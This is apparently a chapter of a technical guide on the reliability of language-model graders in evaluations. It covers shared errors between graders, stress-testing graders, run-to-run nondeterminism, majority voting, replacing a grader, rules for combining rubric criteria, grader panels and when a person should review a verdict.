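Agreement between two model graders can come from shared mistakes. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 20 of 200 replies. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 2 replies, and they will agree on 82% of the verdicts. If both are wrong on the same 14 replies, they will agree on 94%. The higher agreement makes the graders look more trustworthy, but each is still right 90% of the time.

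Detecting shared error requires human labels. For each output, the evaluator records whether each of two graders was wrong, then calculates the correlation between the two records. In the example, the correlation is zero for the first pair and 0.67 for the second. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight graders from two model families, uses this correlation to test whether graders err independently. If they don't, a vote among them will repeat the mistakes they share.

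Raina and colleagues report an apparently strong case of shared error. GPT-5.4 analyzed the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model graders (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how fully the analyses covered each of four legal steps, using the court's reasoning as the standard. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16–0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were consistent with "a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment".

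The low alpha among the students weakens that conclusion. Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to ratings bunched at the top of the scale. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, chance alone produces most of that agreement. Scores this close together leave little variation for a grader to match, and much of that variation is noise.

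If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's scores, the standard Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the average of three students' scores at roughly 0.27 ÷ 1.18 = 0.23. Even a grader that measured true quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48 with that average, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is fairly good. The models may share an error, or they may measure quality more consistently than the students do, but we can't tell which from these correlations.

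The study's other results are mixed. The models scored the third step, whether the state had a legitimate aim, lowest under two of the three prompts given to GPT-5.4, while the students consistently found more fault with the fourth step, whether the restriction was proportionate. That suggests a real difference in judgment. But the models and the students ranked the three prompts in the same order, so a researcher who only wanted to pick the best prompt could have used either group's scores. To settle the question, a study would need analyses that vary more in quality and raters who agree on them.

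### Stress-testing a grader

An evaluator can check for several of these errors before using a grader. The Judge Reliability Harness, free software from the research organization RAND, takes outputs with known labels, uses a language model to alter them, and checks whether the grader still gives the right verdict. Some changes should leave the verdict the same and others should reverse it, as in the test by Chen and colleagues. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered output.

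*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as graders. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on the responses to dangerous or harmful requests in FORTRESS and HarmBench, and scored the school essays in PERSUADE from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the expected label, averaged over the four graders.

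| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Blank lines, extra spaces or indents | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer, with the same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

No grader was reliable on every test. The table only partly supports Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more harm than paraphrasing. On PERSUADE, the graders matched the expected score for just 38% of the unaltered copies, so the low match rates after layout changes probably reflect disagreement about the scores. Layout did seem to matter on HarmBench, where changing it lowered the match rate by 6 to 18 points. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more harm than layout changes. Lengthening the text lowered the match rate on FORTRESS and raised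 it on HarmBench, so these results show no consistent length bias. Most tests used about ten texts, so one verdict could move a grader's score by up to 10 points.

The last row is the most worrying. When the harness rewrote FORTRESS responses to change the correct verdict, the graders gave the new verdict only half the time, no better than guessing. Some rewrites may not have changed the correct verdict, although the reviewers accepted them all.

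The harness can also edit agent transcripts. Dev and colleagues used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, to make 16 transcripts that broke the rubric and 16 that met it. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, wrongly passed five bad transcripts and wrongly failed one good one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly passed two bad ones and wrongly failed four good ones. Both made six errors, but Opus was too lenient and Gemini too strict. GPT-4o and the much cheaper Llama 4 Maverick made three errors each. People had to correct 14 of the 16 bad transcripts by hand, mainly because the safety training of the model that wrote them interfered.

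These graders are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores will go out of date before the method does. The refund shop could apply the method to 50 labeled replies by changing the layout of each one, padding it, and then altering a single fact, such as the request date. It should compare each new verdict with both the grader's verdict on the original reply and the human label. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a blank line changed the verdict or the grader had already misjudged the original reply.

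## Why the same grader gives different verdicts on the same output

The refund shop's model grader may give different verdicts on the same reply on Monday and Tuesday, even with the same prompt and settings. Some causes are settings the shop controls, and others arise in the provider's data center.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities. If "pass" has a probability of 0.7 and "fail" 0.3, a grader that writes only its verdict will fail the same output in about three runs out of ten. Lower temperatures favor the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

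In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, changed their verdicts between runs. For each of 29 tasks, each model chose the better of two answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's differed from the same model's majority verdict on the task. At temperature 0, with ten runs per task, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's systems, but the protocol also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so position bias may explain part of it.

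Temperature 0 can also hide a grader's uncertainty. Suppose a grader that writes only its verdict gives "pass" a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 similar replies. At temperature 1 it passes about 60 of them, and at temperature 0 it passes all 100. Temperature 0 makes the verdicts more repeatable, but it raises the pass rate by about 40 percentage points, and the results don't show that the verdicts were uncertain. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a similar warning from Miller, whose example shows the expected score rising from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.

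### Arithmetic that depends on other users' requests

A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory leaves nothing to chance. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3 235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

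The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the computer does the addition first, because rounding removes the 0.1, but as 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A request's token probabilities therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, since an identical batch gives an identical result every time. Users can't control which other requests share their batch.

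Such small differences matter only when the model was close to choosing another token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four smaller models in batches of 2 to 16 requests and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. This suggests that a grader's verdict is more likely to change on a borderline reply than on an obviously bad one. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run might show how much the output would vary, without the need for repeated runs. That would be simplest for a grader that writes only a verdict. If it writes an explanation first, the runs can diverge many words before the verdict, as the Feynman responses did.

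Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. With this "batch-invariant" version, all 1,000 responses were identical. It was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach as an option in SGLang, free software for running models. An evaluator can therefore get repeatable output from an open-weight grader on its own hardware. Didenko and colleagues report that commercial services offer no such guarantee, and quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic".

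### Routing and changes of model

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a routing step sends each token through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts. If requests in the same batch compete for the same experts, another user's request can affect which experts process the grader's prompt. Providers may also spread requests across different generations of hardware. Ayyagari lists routing, hardware and batching as likely reasons why graders' verdicts change at temperature 0, but could not separate their effects without access to the provider's systems. Routing does not always need a separate fix, since the Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts and fixing the arithmetic was enough to make its responses identical.

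The provider may also change the model. Evaluators often call a model by an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. Using a dated snapshot name instead would fix the version. Ayyagari used aliases and confirmed that the version the service reported stayed the same throughout. Checking the reported version gives only partial protection, since a provider can change its serving software without changing that version.

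An announced change of grader can alter results too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the grader in Ayyagari's study, about 5 of the 45 possible pairs among ten models switched order in one benchmark's ranking. On MT-Bench, the average score for the same answers fell from 8.33 to 7.64 out of 10.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose a grader passes an output with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. Two runs differ if the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse, and each of these has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The flip rate is therefore

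2*p*(1 − *p*)

One remedy is to run the grader five times and record the majority verdict. The table shows how much this helps.

| Chance of a pass on one run | Two single runs differ | Majority of five is a pass | Two majorities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 32% | 94% | 11% |
| 60% | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 16% | 27% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps a lot when the grader clearly favors one verdict, but hardly at all when its verdicts are split nearly 50/50. If the grader gives one verdict on 80% of runs, a majority vote over seven runs will match that verdict at least 95% of the time. If it gives one verdict on only 60% of runs, the same reliability takes about 65 runs.

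Repeated grading can make the verdict less accurate, as the last row shows. Suppose a reply deserves to pass, but the grader passes it only 30% of the time. A single run is then right 30% of the time, but a majority of five runs is right only 16% of the time. Taking a majority reduces noise by making the grader's usual verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong.

Yagubyan estimated how many runs a majority vote needs. On average, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, a majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. The tasks varied widely. Three runs were enough to reach 95% on the 14 tasks where the graders were steadiest, but the other 15 tasks needed more than 50. The study used older models and deliberately paired good answers of similar quality, so 11 runs is not a general rule.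 It also measured agreement with the grader's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. For a grader that passes an output in 80% of runs, this definition gives 20%, while the formula above gives 32%, so published flip rates are comparable only if the studies define them the same way.

### Ten re-runs of four graders

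Ayyagari uses the definition based on pairs of runs. Four graders at temperature 0 compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed reference model, and repeated every comparison ten times. The prompts came from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts).

| Grader | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
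| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The 5% average flip rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main grader, came entirely from 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those, two runs differed about 40% of the time, and half of the comparisons split 7 to 3 or closer. On the rest, the grader gave the same verdict all ten times. The other graders had similar flip rates, from 34% to 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts changed. The graders therefore differed mainly in how many comparisons they judged inconsistently.

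Given this pattern, the shop could reduce the number of runs by grading every reply two or three times, then using more runs or a human reviewer only for replies whose verdict changed. This will miss some close calls. If a grader passes a reply 80% of the time, three runs will all agree in 52% of cases.

On MT-Bench, the graders scored follow-up answers without seeing the first turn, and this missing context made their scores less consistent. Between two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed which of two models scored higher, or whether they tied, on 5.4% of first-turn comparisons and 7.5% of follow-ups. An evaluator who finds a high flip rate should therefore check the prompt for missing evidence before paying for more runs.

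Most of the noise in the verdicts did not affect the rankings. With Gemini as grader, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs on both benchmarks. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which were almost tied on AlpacaEval 2, swapped places in four of the ten runs. Other graders produced less stable rankings on Arena-Hard. With Sonnet 4.5 as grader, the top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Even with Haiku 4.5, which hardly ever changed a verdict, the top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

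The choice of prompts added more uncertainty to the rankings than the graders' inconsistency did. When Gemini graded Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate with 95% confidence. Ayyagari calculates that the number would still be six if Gemini never changed its verdict.

Suppose the shop's grader passes 80% of 200 replies and has an average flip rate of 5%. Grader noise alone gives the pass rate a standard error of √(0.05 ÷ 2 ÷ 200), or 1.1 percentage points. The standard error from all random sources, including which customers happened to write in, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or 2.8 points. Removing all grader noise would reduce this only to 2.6 points, so the shop would gain more by grading new replies than by grading the same ones again.

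Ayyagari's figures for how often verdicts change may be too low, because the provider could have returned some stored responses instead of running the grader again. If it did this more often for some models than for others, that would explain part of the large gap between Haiku and the other graders. All four graders ran on Google's cloud platform, and Gemini had the smallest possible reasoning allowance, so other setups could give different rates. The graders were also choosing between answers, which may produce more close calls than applying a clear pass/fail criterion.

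### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Graders can be much more consistent on yes/no questions. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against yes/no criteria, 90 times each at temperature 0. Agreement between runs averaged more than 99%. The smallest model was less consistent on criteria that combined several conditions, with agreement as low as 88.6%. This is another reason to give each condition its own criterion.

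The graders' reasons were far less consistent than their verdicts. Shergadwala used software to group each grader's explanations by the evidence in them, then measured the share of runs in the largest group.

| Criterion | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The career statement feels action-oriented | 35% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
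| The review contains a specific phrase about areas for growth | 99% |

When checking the 200-word limit, a grader might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and answer "yes" both times. The results don't establish Shergadwala's claim that graders invent such numbers to support a verdict they would give anyway. The graders had to write the explanation before the verdict, and "yes" follows from either count. The study also did not measure how often the verdicts were correct. For the subjective criteria, different energetic verbs quoted in two runs may both be good evidence, and the grouping rule was strict enough to separate some explanations that differed only slightly.

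If a grader's word counts for one review range from 185 to 192, it can't be trusted on a review of 203 words. Its steady verdicts on shorter reviews hide this problem, but reading its explanations from two or three runs on the same output would reveal it. Shergadwala recommends counting words with code, which gives the same number every time.

### What changes when the grader changes

Rewording a grader's prompt can affect its verdicts more than rerunning the same prompt. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran both on ten tasks with each of the two graders, 20 times per task. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 pairs of task and grader. Some of those majorities were narrow enough that they could have changed by chance, but the result is a good reason to treat a reworded prompt as a new grader and test it again.

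Replacing the grader model can change scores much more. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used two graders to score HealthBench answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as part of *MeditronFO*, a project to build open medical models. OpenAI had already published scores for gpt-oss-120b, using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard subset | Consensus subset |
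|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's published scores) | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers, but the scores they gave on the full benchmark differ by 9.4 points. OpenAI's scores come from a separate set of answers, but that probably doesn't explain the gap between its scores and Gemma's. All the scores in the table are for the model's lowest reasoning setting, yet Gemma's scores on the full benchmark and the hard subset are higher than even OpenAI's scores for the highest setting.

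Subtracting a constant would not make the scores comparable, because the difference between them varies by subset. Gemma's score is 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark, 11.6 higher on the hard subset and 6.4 lower on the consensus subset. The consensus subset uses only 34 general criteria, on which Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore compare models only when the same grader has scored them.

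They also tested Gemma against physicians' labels on 29,511 judgments. Its macro F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against one another. This supports using Gemma as a grader, but all of those judgments concern the general criteria, so they do not show whether Gemma or GPT-4.1 is closer to physicians on the conversation-specific criteria, where Gemma was more lenient.

### Keeping a record and replacing a grader

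To reproduce a verdict, an evaluator needs the stored record described earlier (model version, prompt, rubric version, settings and raw reply) and the parser, the code that extracts the verdict from the reply. Running the parser on the raw reply recomputes the recorded verdict exactly, whereas running the grader again may produce a different verdict.

The record should include the model version the service reports, the model name in the request, the date and the platform. If the evaluator runs the grader several times, the record should include every verdict, because a majority of "pass" could mean five votes to none or three to two. Anyone measuring a flip rate should also turn off the provider's response caching where possible, since a cached response will always match the first one.

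Providers retire models, so any long-running eval will eventually need a new grader. The shop can prepare for this in four steps:

1. While the old grader is still available, choose a fixed set of replies with human labels, including plenty of failures and close calls. Run the old grader on the set at least twice and store the results.
2. Run the new grader on the same replies with the same prompt and rubric, also at least twice.
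3. Compare both graders with the human labels, one criterion at a time, and with each other.
4. If the new grader is good enough, use it to re-judge stored replies from earlier versions of the agent. These scores become the new baseline.

Suppose two runs of the old grader differ on 6 of 200 replies, while the old and new graders differ on 22. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the 22 differences. If 17 of those replies go from fail to pass and 5 go from pass to fail, the pass rate rises by 6 points even though the agent hasn't changed. The human labels show whether the 17 were good replies that the old grader wrongly failed or bad replies that the new grader wrongly passed.

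The fourth step is necessary even if the new grader is more accurate, because otherwise the 6 points will look like an improvement in the agent. If the shop did not keep the earlier replies, it should start a new series of scores and mark the date of the change.

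## Combining criteria, votes and human review into one verdict

The day-45 reply meets four of the five refund criteria but fails the one on remedies. Whether it passes depends on the rule that combines the five answers.

### Three rules for combining criteria

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders, which work equally well for criteria. Let *vᵢ* be 1 if the output meets criterion *i* and 0 if it does not, *wᵢ* the weight of that criterion, and *t* a threshold. The output passes:

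- under an all-must-pass rule, if *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ = 1;
- under a weighted rule, if Σ*wᵢvᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ* ≥ *t*;
- under a weighted rule with critical criteria, if Σ*wᵢvᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ* ≥ *t* and *vᵢ* = 1 for every critical criterion.

Suppose the shop sets *t* at 0.75 and chooses the weights below. The last column is for a second reply that makes no unauthorized offer but doesn't express regret.

| | Weight | Critical? | Day-45 reply | Reply without regret |
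|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 3 | yes | met | met |
| Remedies are in the policy | 2 | yes | not met | met |
| Gives the 30-day limit | 2 | no | met | met |
| Expresses regret | 1 | no | met | not met |
| Order record matches | 2 | yes | met | met |
| **All must pass** | | | fail | fail |
| **Weighted** | | | pass (0.8) | pass (0.9) |
| **Weighted, with critical criteria** | | | fail | pass |

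Under the weighted rule, a reply can make up for a serious fault with unrelated merits. Penalties reduce this problem but don't remove it. HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out. A criterion with negative points describes a fault, so a reply "meets" it by having the fault. The formula is

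score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a free version of the benchmark, gives the example of a reply to a patient nervous about starting insulin. The reply meets four criteria worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points and has neither of the two faults that lose points, so it scores 22 ÷ 22 = 1. If it had invented clinical information, which loses 8 points, it would score 14 ÷ 22 = 0.64. HealthBench reports average scores, but an evaluator who added a pass mark of 0.6 would pass the reply even with the invented information.

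A reply with enough faults can score below zero. HealthBench keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to the range 0 to 1. *Autorubric*, the grading software by Rao and Callison-Burch, limits each reply's score to that range before averaging. Two replies that score −0.5 and 1 average 0.25 by HealthBench's method and 0.5 by *Autorubric*'s.

Critical criteria fail an output outright if it contains a serious fault. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal exams, cites a Polish study in which a model gave nearly full marks to draft judgments that examiners had failed for fundamental errors, even though the model had the examiners' criteria and solution key. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether a list of errors that fail a script outright would have caught these cases. He also recommends using code to add up the marks, because language models make addition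 mistakes.

The threshold in a weighted rule needs a justification. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues based theirs on answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the benchmark's cases. A separate group of physicians judged each answer against 30 equally weighted criteria. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have failed. The benchmark grades models with GPT-5.1, though, which is stricter than physicians. An evaluator who sets a threshold with one grader should check it again before using another. Zheng and colleagues describe their threshold as a measure of coverage, not a standard of clinical safety.

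### "Not applicable" and "cannot tell"

If a reply grants a refund, the criteria for how to refuse one don't apply. This is different from lacking the evidence to judge a criterion. Nagl argues that graders should keep both cases separate from "not met" and from technical failures such as an unreadable verdict.

| Rule | "Not applicable" | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Ignore the criterion. | Fail if another criterion is not met; otherwise "cannot tell". |
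| Weighted | Ignore the criterion or count it as met. | Calculate the score with the criterion met and not met. If the verdicts differ, "cannot tell". |
| Weighted, with critical criteria | As for the weighted rule; the criterion cannot fail the output. | Fail if a critical criterion is not met or the higher score is below *t*. Pass if every critical criterion is met and the lower score reaches *t*. Otherwise "cannot tell". |

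Under a weighted rule, ignoring a criterion changes how much the others count. Suppose a reply correctly grants a refund but adds an unauthorized voucher. Without the criteria on reason and regret, it scores 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 and fails, while the day-45 refusal has the same fault but scores 0.8 and passes. Counting the two criteria as met gives both replies 0.8, which suits the shop but would not suit every eval. Nagl describes an exam in which question A carries four points and question B six, and a candidate gives a defensible answer to A that makes B irrelevant. Marking the script out of ten penalizes a valid answer, but marking it out of four gives full marks for less work. Counting B as met would award six points for work the candidate didn't do, so the examiner has to decide how many points the shorter answer deserves.

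Ignoring a "cannot tell" is riskier. Suppose the order record for the day-45 reply is missing. The weighted score would be 0.6 if the reply failed the record check and 0.8 if it passed, so the verdict is "cannot tell". By default, *Autorubric* drops criteria the grader can't assess, which gives 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The reply would just pass, although nobody knows whether the agent issued a refund.

### How small errors add up

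Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and when an output meets a criterion, the grader marks it as met 97% of the time. If the grader's errors are independent, it marks all ten as met for a fully correct output with probability 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74. A rule that requires every criterion to pass therefore fails 26% of fully correct outputs. It would fail 14% with five criteria and 60% with thirty. To fail only 5% with ten criteria, the grader would have to mark each met criterion correctly 99.5% of the time.

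The share of correct outputs that the rule fails depends on how much the grader's mistakes overlap. It is only 3% if the grader makes all its mistakes on the same few outputs, perhaps because it misread them, and 30% if no two mistakes fall on the same output.

Requiring eight of ten criteria protects fully correct outputs from grader errors but makes the verdicts on other outputs unstable. The table assumes that the grader also rejects each unmet criterion 97% of the time and that its errors vary randomly between runs.

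| Criteria truly met | All must pass: chance of a pass | All must pass: two runs differ | Eight of ten: chance of a pass | Eight of ten: two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 39% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 2% | 4% | 97% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 80% | 33% |
| 7 | near 0 | near 0 | 7% | 13% |

Under both rules, verdicts are least stable for outputs that barely deserve to pass. Under an all-must-pass rule, those are the fully correct outputs, so verdicts become less stable as the agent improves. The shop can get fewer wrong and unstable verdicts by removing criteria it would never fail a reply for and by using code to check the remaining criteria where code can decide them.

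### Panels of graders

A panel consists of several graders, or several runs of one grader, that vote on the same output. Under a unanimous-to-pass rule, an output passes only if every grader passes it. Under a unanimous-to-fail rule, it fails only if every grader fails it. If *k* graders have sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and their errors are independent, the panel's rates are:

- unanimous to pass: sensitivity *s*ᵏ, specificity 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ;
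- unanimous to fail: sensitivity 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, specificity *c*ᵏ.

The shop's grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The table compares it with panels of three such graders.

| Rule | Good replies wrongly failed | Bad replies wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 35% |
| Unanimous to pass | 14% | 6% |
| Unanimous to fail | 0.01% | 78% |

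Majority voting reduces both kinds of error here, but the unanimous rules reduce one and increase the other, so the choice depends on which error does more harm. In a study of answers to pancreatic cancer patients, Zhao and colleagues split each answer into separate factual claims and counted a claim as wrong only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rejected it. One wrong claim marked the whole answer as containing an error, so a single grader's false alarms would have accumulated across the claims. In a manual check of 100 answers, the method had a false alarm rate of 5.8% and missed 3.2% of errors. Zhao and colleagues do not report the rates for either model alone, so the benefit of using a second model is unknown.

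Voting reduces errors much less when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 10% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of outputs, and with nine graders on only 0.09%. If instead all the graders are wrong on the same 5% of outputs and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong on 5.8%, and adding more graders can't bring this below 5%.

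Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the reference. If φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors, a panel of *k* graders is worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391 = 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Methods that give better graders more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

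Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible minority answers. Kohli also identified the best model from the same items, which an evaluator could not do in advance. But panels also showed little benefit in *Autorubric*'s tests. On 480 decisions about chatbot conversations, a panel of models from three families matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for its best member alone. Repeated runs of that member added at most 1.1 points. Each setup ran only once, so small differences may be noise.

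### The MagicSchool deployment

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 model graders to look for failures such as mishandling a student's distress, excessive praise or cut-off responses. The graders flag outputs without blocking them, and analysts decide whether the product needs to change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that most flags were wasting the analysts' time. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of grading, it did not confirm 94% of them.

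The team made three changes:

- Sixteen of the graders became unanimous-to-fail panels, each consisting of three to five runs of one model. The other five still run once.
- The team chose a model for each grader separately.
- It softened most of the rubrics so that a response failed only for a clear and substantial fault.

The grader for excessive praise used to fail a response with three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if the praise is unmistakably excessive, dominates the response, and includes at least five such phrases.

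The team compared the old and new setups on 2,482 synthetic cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe test failures caught, by grader | 73–100% | 100% |

Analysts now have far fewer false alarms to read, but how much the panels contributed is less clear. When the team kept the rubrics fixed and ran three of the graders three times instead of once, flags fell by about 40%. The readability grader, which ran only once, went from flagging 11.28% of cases to none, so its whole improvement came from the new rubric and model. Rohlfs and colleagues also judge from their records that the rubrics mattered most. This is plausible because a rubric that penalizes ordinary encouragement produces the same false alarm on every run.

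Panels also can't explain why the number of real failures found rose from 24 to 43, since a unanimity rule can only remove flags. The team had made nine rubrics stricter about certain priority failures, which may have contributed to the rise. It also checked the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules for part of the earlier set and reading all of the later one by hand, so the precision figures are not strictly comparable. The team had also tuned the graders on the same cases.

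The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 570 synthetic failures, with 12 to 79 for each grader. The team used them to check whether they had softened a rubric too much, and rejected one version of the student-safety rubric because it passed a reply that answered an academic question but ignored the student's signs of distress.

The set can't show how many real failures the graders miss. People reviewed every case and dropped any that seemed borderline. For most categories, the team also dropped cases on which people and model graders disagreed, which would remove the failures that models tend to overlook. For the most serious categories, the team required a grader to catch every case before deploying it. The numbers are also small, so a grader that catches 12 out of 12 cases could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

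A panel that must be unanimous to fail a response is most likely to miss the less obvious failures. If a grader fails a bad response on 80% of runs, a panel of five independent runs flags it only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. MagicSchool records split votes at a lower priority, but each panel stops at the first pass, so one in five of these bad responses would pass on the first run and leave no sign of a problem. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a queue that guides product decisions but say it would be wrong for live moderation. It would also be wrong for estimating a pass rate, because the panel passes so many of the less obvious failures.

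### When a person should decide

The procedure below checks outputs with code where possible, then with three runs of a model grader. A person reviews the outputs that these checks leave undecided and a random sample of the rest.

```
for each output:
    answer every criterion that code can decide
    if those answers do not already settle the verdict:
        for each remaining criterion:
            run the model grader three times
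            if all three answers match: record that answer
            otherwise: record cannot_tell

    machine_verdict = combine(answers)   # pass, fail or cannot_tell

    if machine_verdict is cannot_tell: add to the review queue
    else if random() < audit_rate: add to the review queue
    else: final_verdict = machine_verdict

shuffle the review queue
for each output in the queue:
    first_verdict = the person's verdict, machine answers hidden
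    show the machine's answers and explanations
    final_verdict = the person's verdict after reading them
    store all three verdicts
```

A split vote on a minor criterion doesn't need human review if the combination rule gives the same verdict either way. The random sample includes outputs that failed a code check, because these checks can reject good outputs. Nagl would also send an answer to a person if it takes an unforeseen approach, contradicts itself or falls near the pass mark, however confident the grader is.

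Reviewing only the disputed outputs would miss errors that all the graders share. In the example of three graders with half their errors in common, about 142 of 1,000 outputs produce a split vote. A person who judged all 142 correctly would fix only 7 or 8 wrong majority verdicts. The other 50 wrong verdicts are unanimous, so the reviewer would never see them. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of Kohli's items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Three runs of one model are likely to share more errors than three different models.

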